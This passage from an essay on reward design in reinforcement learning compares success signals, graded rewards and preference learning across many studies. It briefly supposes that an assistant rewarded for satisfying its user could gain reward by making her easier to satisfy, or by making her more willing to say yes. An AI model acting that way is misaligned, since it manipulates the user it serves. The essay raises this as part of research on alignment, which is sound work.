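People can also write a reward function without the agent taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. They assume that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in those situations:

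P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces)

The number β represents how good the designer is at designing rewards. The agent infers from the reward she wrote which rewards she might have meant.

For example, a designer tests a robot on a map with two routes to a target. One crosses eight squares of dirt, and the other crosses two squares of dirt and four of grass. She can write a reward that avoids grass, which sends the robot along the longer route, or one that ignores grass, which sends it along the shorter route. She writes the first. The robot considers two possibilities, which it initially treats as equally likely:

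| What she really wants | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each square costs 1, but grass costs 3 | −8 | −14 | 99.8% |
| Every square costs 1 | −8 | −6 | 12% |

After reading her reward, the robot is 89% confident that she minds about grass.

The robot then meets lava, which was not on the map. Her reward has no term for lava, so a robot that took it literally would treat crossing lava as harmless. But neither route on the test map included lava, so the numbers in the table would be the same however bad lava is. She would have been just as likely to write this reward whether she thought lava was harmless or fatal. The robot should therefore remain as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw her reward.

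Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this reasoning with cautious planning, in which the robot chooses the route that does best under the worst plausible reward. In simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava when it could tell the types of terrain apart, and also avoided it when it had only raw measurements and no category for lava. The robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into a familiar type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

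The experiments used simulated designers whose mistakes were random, while real designers make systematic ones, such as rewarding a means as if it were the end. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases.

An agent could interpret a success signal in the same way. If a designer defined success as reaching the target while thinking of maps without lava, her definition doesn't settle whether the robot may drive through lava. The robot's uncertainty about what she wants protects it here, and it can have that uncertainty with either kind of reward.

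### Helping designers find their mistakes

Asking the designer works best if the questions are about cases where her reward is likely to be wrong. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that looks for such cases while she is still writing the reward. It keeps a set of reward functions she might have meant, finds a new situation that would best distinguish between them, and prompts her to revise her reward for it. Then it updates the set and repeats.

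The researchers tested the system with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. Over four rounds, the experts worked with situations that the system chose, situations that looked difficult because of nearby cars and obstacles, or random ones. The researchers then tested the rewards in new situations and counted violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The rewards that experts designed with the system's help led to the fewest violations.

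Some of the situations that best exposed mistakes were uncrowded. In one, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with only two other cars. Experts also gave some of their worst ratings to behaviour that broke none of the seven criteria, such as narrowly missing another car. A success check based on those criteria would have passed such behaviour.

This was a small study of 36 reward designs in a simple simulator, and the method needs a realistic range of situations. Still, the study supports the view that people can correct a reward more easily than they can get it right the first time. The method also combines writing preferences with inferring them, since the designer writes a reward and the system infers what she meant.

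### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods assume that people have preferences to infer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that preferences change as people learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances. People sometimes change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better. An assistant that serves someone for years therefore has no single set of preferences to learn.

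The assistant may also influence those preferences. If it is rewarded for satisfying its user, it can get more reward by making her easier to satisfy. One answer is to aim for what she would want if she were better informed. This works when she changes her mind because she has learned something, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes make people neither better nor worse informed. In those cases, someone has to decide which influences are legitimate, and her preferences cannot settle this because they are what is changing.

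Yes-or-no success signals have the same problem if the user decides what counts as success. An assistant could make the user more willing to say yes, just as it could change which of two answers she prefers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think learning a reward is reasonable for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People usually know how to trade cost against quality in these tasks, and a system restricted to them can do only so much damage if it gets the trade-off wrong. For a general assistant, they instead propose targeting the standards a good assistant should meet, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

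Developers could keep collecting comparisons and training reward models, but ask which answer better meets an agreed standard. The people who compare language models' answers often judge how well each answer follows the instructions rather than which one they would like to receive. A patient who washes his hands compulsively may well prefer a therapist who lets him carry on, but a judge who applies the standards of good therapy would favour one who helps him stop.

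## Do people state goals more accurately than rewards?

People write reward functions badly, but that alone doesn't favour success signals, because a designer who can't put numbers on what she wants may be just as bad at defining success. Researchers often assumed that goals are easier to state than rewards, but earlier studies covered only rewards, and the first direct comparison didn't appear until 2025.

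### Experts who taught an agent to drink

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to teach an agent to eat. The task used a version of the grid on which Singh and colleagues had tested thousands of reward functions. The agent could not eat while thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each of an episode's 200 steps. It was hungry unless it had just eaten.

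The researchers told participants that the objective was for the agent to eat as much as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have expressed the objective directly by giving a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added shaping.

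The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether an agent following it would eat as much as possible. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, 47% did. The first 12 participants worked on a grid of 36 squares, and four of their rewards passed the opposite-corners test. After watching them struggle, the researchers switched to 16 squares, and 10 of the remaining 18 rewards passed.

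One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. These were P25's rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller grid. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 a step. If it walks to the food without getting thirsty, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way. It can then eat for about ten steps before thirst stops it, which earns about 10, but it loses 9 walking back thirsty. The round trip takes 28 steps and earns about 3.7, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

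The agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it reaches the food, in which case it has to turn back without eating. The best policy under P25's reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

Each of the four numbers is a sensible rating of a single moment, but the agent adds the ratings up over time. Of the participants, 83% set rewards by weighing how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Even P23, who warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. With food three steps away, a trip with ten steps of eating yields about 11.4 under this function, compared with 8 for drinking. With food nine steps away, even a lucky trip yields only about the same as drinking, so the agent stays at the water.

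Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had already tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one of these algorithms kept the agent fed for an average of 28 steps per training episode with a reward that participant P20 tried and rejected, but for only about 0.2 steps with the reward P20 submitted. On a stricter test that averaged results over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted their rewards.

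Booth and colleagues also trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how much the agents ate. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no correlation (0.07) with the ranking at 0.8. When a designer picks a reward by trial and error, her results may therefore reflect her algorithm more than the reward.

This is good evidence that experts can spoil a clear objective by turning it into graded rewards. It doesn't show that they would have stated the objective well, because the researchers stated it for them. The simple correct reward also counted the steps on which the agent was fed, so the return could be anything from 0 to 200, whereas a success signal is usually 1 or 0. To score a whole episode that way, somebody would have had to decide how much eating was enough.

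### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

Published reward functions have similar faults. In their review of 19 papers on self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues examined ten reward functions in detail. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

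One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of extra speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car moves entirely into another lane, but only 0.00002 if the car is a total wreck, which is equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves out of its lane and crashes halfway gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points, while a parked car gets 0.

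The other two reward functions put the outcomes in the right order, so the researchers checked how much risk they would accept. They calculated the indifference point, which is the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One of the two was Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing junctions, which gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 20 steps, so its return is 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 100-step time limit returns −1. If p is the probability of crossing safely, driving and waiting have equal expected returns when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 0.83. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than waiting whenever fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. Each crossing is about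 20 metres long, so that allows a crash every 110 metres.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Low penalties also have a practical defence, because an agent that loses a lot for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper level as the agent improves.

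A success signal does no better on this test. If arriving scores 1 and both crashing and staying parked score 0, the indifference point is p = 0, so the car should drive if it has any chance of arriving. If the designer also counts staying parked as a success, driving can never score higher than staying parked.

Another example from the same review does favour success signals. Suppose a car gets reward for the share of the route it covers. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway then has the same average return as one that cancels half its rides and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the service that cancels, and a success signal gives that service the higher average score, 0.5 against 0. But they point out that where the taxi stops short can matter a lot or a little, since a passenger on her way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack.

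### Goals and rewards side by side

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked the same people to state both goals and rewards. They recruited participants online, and most had never taken a course in AI. Each participant watched videos of a robot or car doing a simple job, then tried to write an objective that would make an agent behave the same way. The jobs were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in an electric car that might need charging.

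Each job involved six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. To state a goal, participants selected the facts that should be true at the end. To state a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking each action while each fact was true. For example, the robot might get 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

After the main study, the researchers ran two smaller variants to explain its surprising results. In another study, they gave people a goal or a reward and asked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

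| Study | People | Answers of each kind | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show when facts become false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase job only, with points for facts instead of actions | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main study, people wrote correct rewards more than twice as often as correct goals. Their most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, after seeing the robot pick up the suitcase, carry it and put it down, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal. No behaviour could achieve that goal, because it required the suitcase to be both held and put down. About three quarters of the wrong goals included facts that didn't belong, and hardly any left out a necessary fact.

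People confused means with ends when they defined success. A reward table that gives points for picking up the suitcase may do no harm, because the robot can collect them on the way to the goal. When the videos also showed which facts had become false, most people stated the goal correctly. Part of the problem therefore seems to have been that people misunderstood what a goal was, and a better explanation could help.

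An impossible goal is probably easier for the designer to notice than a bad reward, because a success signal based on it would stay at 0 however long the agent trained. P25's agent would earn plenty of reward without ever eating, so someone who watched only the return could think training was going well. Rani and colleagues counted mistakes but didn't measure how much harm each would do, so equally accurate goals and rewards may not be equally risky.

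The marking also favoured rewards. The researchers compared each goal with a list of correct facts, but they tested each reward by calculating the behaviour it would produce. A reward counted as correct even if it made other behaviours as good as the intended one, so a table full of zeros would be correct because it makes every behaviour optimal. Without the four answers that allowed other behaviours in this way, the share of correct rewards in the main study falls from 47% to 38%, which is still twice the figure for goals.

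Goals took less work than rewards. In the main study, people took an average of 82 seconds to state a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward. They rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and 87% found goals easier. They also seem to have felt more successful with goals, rating their performance at 14.2 out of 20, compared with 10.2 for rewards, even though most of their goals were wrong. In the prediction study, the difference in time was not statistically significant.

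These results undermine the assumption that people state goals more accurately than rewards, but they are too limited to establish the opposite. With 15 answers of each kind from five people, the study could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. The tasks involved no chance, and participants could read every relevant fact. They were also copying behaviour from a video, which may have encouraged them to list its steps. Someone who wants her kitchen cleaned has no video to copy and must work out what she wants as well as how to express it.

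### Checking a reward against examples

Much of the trouble with rewards comes from not seeing what they add up to, and software can help with this. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's choices between pairs of outcomes:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

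In their example, the car can arrive, stay parked, crash, or take the gamble that ends in a crash one time in ten. These four options make six pairs. The reward function disagrees with most people on only one pair, preferring the gamble to staying parked, so it scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A success signal makes the same mistake and also treats staying parked and crashing as equal, so it scores (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55.

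The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent. Without help, they picked the better one 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% of the time when they also had a chart. The example rankings were unusually reliable because they came from the task's own measure rather than from a person.

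A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the coefficient also helps people write rewards. Another 11 practitioners chose weights for eight features of a simulated moon landing. All of them could see 15 comparisons that one of the researchers had made between pairs of video clips, along with the returns that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

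The groups were tiny and the results varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Participants with the coefficient reported about 30% less mental workload, but still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

The moon-landing task gives some of the best evidence that success can be easier to state than a reward. The researchers defined success in one line, as touching down with at least one leg on the pad. Trained practitioners made dozens of adjustments to the reward's eight weights, but agents trained on the rewards they produced without the coefficient usually failed to land on the pad. The definition is easy to state partly because it leaves much out, such as how much fuel the lander uses.

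Language models also have trouble turning written objectives into rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving. They found that giving a model an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often led to no better reward function than giving it no description.

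Their own method has the model propose features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. It then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, and learns the features' weights from choices between the outcomes. The resulting rewards agreed better with the intended ones, as measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient. These tasks are much closer to a complicated environment than a small grid is, but the choices came from a reward function or a language model rather than people, so the study provides little evidence about what people can express.

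### Stating success and recognising it

The third premise of the argument for success signals is that people can state success, or at least recognise it. These abilities differ because a designer who states success in advance has to anticipate what might happen, whereas she can recognise it afterwards just by judging what did happen.

Recognising success seems the easier of the two. The two people who rated robot videos for the BIRD benchmark agreed fairly well on whether a robot had completed its task, but less well on whether it had moved naturally. Recognition can fail too, since people sometimes don't notice when an experimenter replaces the option they chose with another.

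*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) argues that people often start working with an AI system before they have a complete "target", its term for whatever determines what counts as a successful outcome. Looking at drafts and alternatives can make the target more precise, or change it altogether. A couple planning a kitchen might ask for as much storage as possible, then see the first drawing and realise that they care more about keeping the window. If a designer fixes the success check before training, she may commit the agent to her first idea.

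If people are good at recognising good results, that supports asking them to judge finished attempts. It doesn't favour yes-or-no answers over comparisons, because someone who can tell whether a kitchen is clean can usually also tell which of two kitchens is cleaner.

### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have compared goals and rewards in a complicated environment where people have to work out their own preferences. A useful experiment could take place in a simulated home, with a robot that tidies up while people and pets move around and things sometimes break. Several hundred participants, some of them experts, would each be assigned at random to one of four methods:

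- writing a definition of success
- writing a graded reward
- judging finished attempts as successes or failures
- comparing pairs of attempts

Everyone would have the same amount of time and the same chance to revise their answers after watching a trained robot. The researchers would have to separate mistakes in the objective from difficulties in learning. They could do this by searching for the best behaviour under each objective with far more computing power than ordinary training uses, and by adding only reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

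To measure accuracy, each participant would watch videos of pairs of robots trained on objectives from all four methods, without knowing which method produced which robot, and choose the one they would rather have at home. The answers couldn't be checked directly against a correct reward function, because nobody would know what it was. Some videos should include rare accidents, and some choices should be between gambles, so that a robot couldn't win just by looking good in ordinary conditions.

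The researchers would then repeat the experiment in homes with more rooms, more objects and more ways for things to go wrong. If people state success more accurately than rewards in complicated environments, robots trained on written definitions of success should outperform those trained on written rewards, and their lead should grow as the homes become more complicated. A shrinking lead would suggest that people leave more out of a definition of success when they have more to think about.

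## Can agents learn complicated tasks from a yes-or-no signal?

Even if the designer defines success exactly right, the agent still has to learn from a signal that carries very little information. A robot that tidies a kitchen for an hour but leaves one cup on the floor gets a 0, the same as a robot that spends the hour spinning in the hall.

Information theory measures how little the signal tells the agent. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its success signal carries on average

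H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A yes-or-no success signal gives the agent an average of one bit of information per episode when success and failure are equally likely, and less otherwise. At a success rate of 1 in 100 the average is 0.08 bits, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.0015 bits. The agent gets only this much from a whole episode, however long it lasts.

### Twenty choices in a row

If a task consists of twenty choices between two options, and all twenty must be right, an agent that guesses succeeds about once in 2²⁰ tries, or once in a million. If someone checks its work after every five choices, the agent can find the right first five in about 2⁵ = 32 tries, then repeat them while it works on the next five. The four stages take about 128 tries altogether.

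Each of these checks is still a yes or no. The agent learns faster because it gets feedback more often, which doesn't require graded scores. But someone has to know what the stages are, and an agent rewarded for reaching them may pursue them for their own sake instead of completing the task, unless the designer uses a safe method such as potential-based shaping.

If the designer can choose where the agent starts, she can reduce the number of tries just as much with a single check at the end. She first starts the agent with fifteen choices already made correctly, so it needs only about 32 tries to finish. Once it can do that reliably, she starts it with ten correct choices, then five, then none. This is called a curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the agent improves.

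In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation, with a curriculum of this kind for two of the three crystal types. It began with crystals tilted by at most 15 degrees. Whenever the success rate over 3,000 episodes passed 90%, the researchers widened the range by 15 degrees, up to 90 degrees. Agents that followed this curriculum needed fewer steps to align a crystal than agents that faced the full range from the start. But they also had a dense reward, so this experiment doesn't show how much a curriculum helps an agent that has only a success signal.

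Another solution is to start with a better agent. One that gets each choice right 90% of the time, instead of 50%, gets all twenty right about once in eight tries. Designers can raise an agent's starting ability by having it imitate demonstrations or by pretraining it on a lot of other data. Longer tasks require a better starting agent. With a hundred choices, an agent that is right 90% of the time succeeds only about once in 38,000 tries. Raising its accuracy to 99% lets it succeed in more than a third of them.

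### When every attempt gets the same score

Many language models learn from groups of attempts at the same question, and a group teaches the model something only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% |
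| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures, but a model with a success rate of 1 in 100 still needs about 100 attempts for each success. The formula is also symmetrical, so the model learns from a question it gets right 99% of the time as rarely as from one it gets wrong 99% of the time. Developers do best with questions of medium difficulty, and which questions those are changes as the model improves.

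This method works for language models largely because of pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero already answered 15.6% of the competition questions correctly. If it had the same success rate on every training question, 93% of its groups of 16 attempts would have contained both correct and incorrect answers. A neural network that starts from random settings would almost never produce a correct answer to reinforce.

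Developers can also make better use of the successes that do occur. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so an improvement from 1% to 2% on a hard question counts the same as one from 50% to 51% on an easier question. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the likelihood of success instead, as is usual in the rest of machine learning, and proves that the standard objective is only a first-order approximation to this. The reason is visible in the series for the logarithm:

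log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Maximising the success rate p is the same as maximising the first term alone, which approximates the logarithm well when p is close to 1 and poorly when p is small. Raising p from 1% to 2% increases its logarithm 35 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, so training on the logarithm puts far more weight on hard questions. The model still needs at least one success on a question before it can learn from it this way.

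### Lessons from failed attempts

The limit of one bit applies to the reward, but the agent also sees what happened during the episode. A hockey player who shoots wide of the net has learned how to hit the spot where the puck went, and would have scored if the net had been there. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used this idea to train agents on binary rewards:

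1. The agent tries to reach a goal and ends up somewhere else.
2. The program stores the attempt as a failure to reach that goal.
3. It also stores a copy in which the goal is the place where the agent ended up, so that the copy counts as a success.
4. The agent learns from both versions. Its policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about one goal can help it to reach others.

Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds.

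The researchers first tested this on a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time to match a random target, and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it does. A standard algorithm learned the task with up to 13 bits, which have about 8,000 possible arrangements. With relabelling, the same algorithm learned it for 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion arrangements.

A simulated robot arm then learned to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and pick up a box, all from binary rewards, and it did better with these than with shaped rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that a shaped reward is often a compromise on the success people care about. To make picking up the box easier to learn, they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table instead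 of in the air, which is also a curriculum.

Later methods such as *GCHR* (2025) still build on relabelling, but it needs a program that can work out which goal a failed attempt would have achieved. That is easy when the goal is a position but much harder for a language model's tasks, because a failed attempt to repair software, for example, is not obviously a successful attempt at anything useful.

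Distant goals are also a problem. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching the real goal through random exploration falls exponentially as its distance from the start grows. The agent may learn a lot about places near the start without ever reaching the real goal.

### One picture of the goal

An agent can sometimes find a distant goal that random behaviour would never reach. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave agents four difficult tasks. In three, a simulated robot arm had to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box or a peg in a hole. In the fourth, the agent had to find its way through a spiral maze. Each agent received one observation of the finished task and no reward.

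To measure how hard the robot tasks were, the researchers ran a policy that chose its actions at random. It did not succeed once in 75 million steps, or 600,000 episodes, on any of the three. Their own agents first succeeded after the following number of attempts, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Block in a bin | 9,329 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |
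| Peg in a hole | 15,895 |

The agents used the contrastive learning method of Eysenbach and colleagues, where a neural network predicts which actions lead to the goal. Liu and colleagues changed only how the agent collects experience. It always aims for the one hard goal, instead of practising on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people.

The agents learned to move the arm, then nudge the object and then pick it up, all before their first success. The researchers had expected the method to work badly, since the network's predictions about a goal that the agent has never reached should be worthless. The agents also did better than those that practised on the range of goals. Different runs found different solutions. In one, the robot pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, and in another it lifted the block and put it down gently.

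An agent with a dense, hand-written reward rarely reached the goal in these tasks, even though the reward it collected rose during training. That agent also used a different learning algorithm, and agents that used the same algorithm with a success signal rarely reached the goal either, with or without hindsight relabelling. The algorithm therefore seems to have mattered more than the reward.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why their method explores so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. The network represents each state as a list of numbers, ψ(state), and the agent behaves as if it received a hidden reward at every step:

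hidden reward = ψ(state) · ψ(goal)

This product measures how similar the state looks to the goal, according to what the network has learned so far. At the start of training, almost every state looks similar to the goal. When the agent explores an area and doesn't find the goal there, those states come to look less similar to the goal, so the agent goes elsewhere. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along its route come to look more similar to the goal, and the agent follows that route again. Bastankhah and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple version without a neural network, which they tested on a maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Other researchers have extended the method to locomotion and to tasks with several agents.

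So the agent builds its own dense reward. This helps people who find rewards hard to write, because they only have to supply an example of the result they want. It is weaker evidence for success signals, because the agent never received one. It learned from every step of every attempt and from a full observation of the goal, which contains far more than one bit. The method also doesn't guarantee thorough exploration. When the researchers gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal and then got stuck.

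### Success signals against denser rewards

A direct comparison should change the reward and keep everything else the same. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* comes fairly close. The model draws its solution to a puzzle as a video, and a program checks whether the video follows the rules. In FlowFree, the model has to join pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid. In Sokoban, it has to push boxes onto marked squares. These were the shares of puzzles solved:

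| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | With a success signal | With a dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | little useful signal | 6.1% |

On mazes, the two rewards differed by only 0.7 points over 1,000 test puzzles, which could easily be chance. On FlowFree, a thousand training steps with the success signal did not raise the success rate. The dense reward tripled it, though the model still failed more than nine puzzles in ten.

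The formula for mixed groups doesn't fully explain why the success signal failed on FlowFree. The model made 16 attempts at each puzzle. If it had a 2.4% chance of solving each puzzle on any given attempt, 32% of the groups would have contained a success, which should have been enough to learn something. It may instead have solved a few easy puzzles nearly every time and the rest almost never, so very few groups were mixed. An average success rate can therefore make a task look more learnable than it is.

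On mazes, demonstrations made a much bigger difference than either reward. The original video model solved no mazes, FlowFree puzzles or Sokoban puzzles. By imitating correct solutions, it reached 66.1% on mazes before any reinforcement learning, but only 2.4% on FlowFree and 2.9% on Sokoban. On those two puzzles, the dense reward then added more than imitation had, but the researchers had to design that reward. For FlowFree, it is a weighted sum of four terms, with the largest weight, 0.35, for leaving the given dots in place and only 0.15 for joining them with valid paths. The reward worked, but a designer could get such weights wrong.

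The crystal-turning agent had an easier time. With a dense reward, it got credit at each step for the angle by which it had moved closer to the target, and with a sparse reward it got only the step penalty and the bonus on arrival. On cubic crystals, the agent learned more slowly from the sparse reward but performed just as well by the end of training. A cubic crystal has several equivalent target orientations and the agent only had to come within five degrees of one, so it probably reached a target by chance fairly often. The sparse reward is also slightly more informative than a yes-or-no success signal, because the penalty per step distinguishes fast successes from slow ones.

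Some researchers combine a yes-or-no reward with partial credit. In *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a real robot arm to uncover a block under a cloth, sweep almonds, put a spatula on a plate and stack two cubes. The robot began with pretraining and 100 demonstrations of each task. A trained model then judged whether the robot had succeeded. This judgement was the whole reward in one version, while the other also gave partial credit for following a route sketched by the language model GPT-4o. The partial credit was always less than the reward for success.

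| | Success signal only | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 55% | 68% |
| A fifth of the demonstrations | 38% | 64% |

These figures combine the four tasks, with 20 trials of each. Partial credit helped most when the robot had few demonstrations. This is consistent with a weaker starting policy succeeding less often, which makes the success signal rarer. Fewer demonstrations also made the success check less accurate. In a simulated sorting task, partial credit alone did worst. The robot needed the success signal to tell attempts that finished the job from those that only stayed close to the route.

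In all three studies, the success signal worked when the agent already succeeded fairly often or could succeed by chance. A designer who relies on such a signal in a complicated environment therefore needs another way to get the agent to that point. Demonstrations, pretraining and curricula can do this without anyone having to express their preferences as numbers. But they take work too, and an agent that starts by copying people may also copy preferences that the success signal leaves out.

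### Many policies with a perfect score

Another difficulty appears after the agent has learned to succeed. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a success signal usually has infinitely many best policies. Suppose a model has five possible answers to a question, of which the first three are right, and initially gives them 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25% of the time. A policy that always gives the first answer has a perfect success rate. So does one that drops the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the right ones, giving them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time, so the reward provides no reason to prefer either policy.

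The second policy, which Dymetman calls the filtered model, is more useful because it keeps the variety of the original. Developers can favour it by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. They then maximise

success rate − β × distance from the original model

where the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the model could produce any set of probabilities at all, the best policy would multiply the original probability of each right answer by e^(1/β) and then rescale everything to add up to 1. As β gets smaller, this approaches the filtered model.

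The penalty also means that somebody again has to choose a weight, β. To reach a 90% success rate, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate β from it.

The trouble arises because real models can't produce every set of probabilities. Dymetman's example is a tiny model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is right if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol using only the previous one, so it has no record of the first symbol when it chooses the last. It can succeed reliably by repeating a single symbol. It wrote 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases with β = 0.2, and 000 alone in 97% of cases with β = 0.1. The filtered model would have given almost half of its probability to the six right answers that don't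 repeat a single symbol throughout.

Dymetman demonstrates the collapse on a toy model and presents it as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, but it matches what researchers have seen in language models trained on success signals. These models are more often right on a single attempt, but if they get many attempts at each question, they sometimes solve fewer questions than the original model did.

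For example, suppose a model solves one question 30% of the time and another 5% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero. The model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 50%. But given a hundred attempts at each question, the original model would almost certainly have solved both, while the trained model solves only one. The trained model also gets no further signal from either question, because every attempt at it now gets the same score.

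Graded rewards don't solve this problem. If one answer scores higher than all the others, a model can maximise its reward only by giving that answer every time, which is even less varied. Dymetman favours changing how developers measure the distance between models, so that a model is penalised more for abandoning right answers. He cites two experimental studies in which this kind of change preserved more variety. In one of them, the models also became more accurate on single attempts.

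### Mathematics problems and freelance projects

In late 2026, the best AI models do far better on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, than on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and has people judge the results. This gap might suggest that models become good at whatever a success signal can reward, but it doesn't settle the question.

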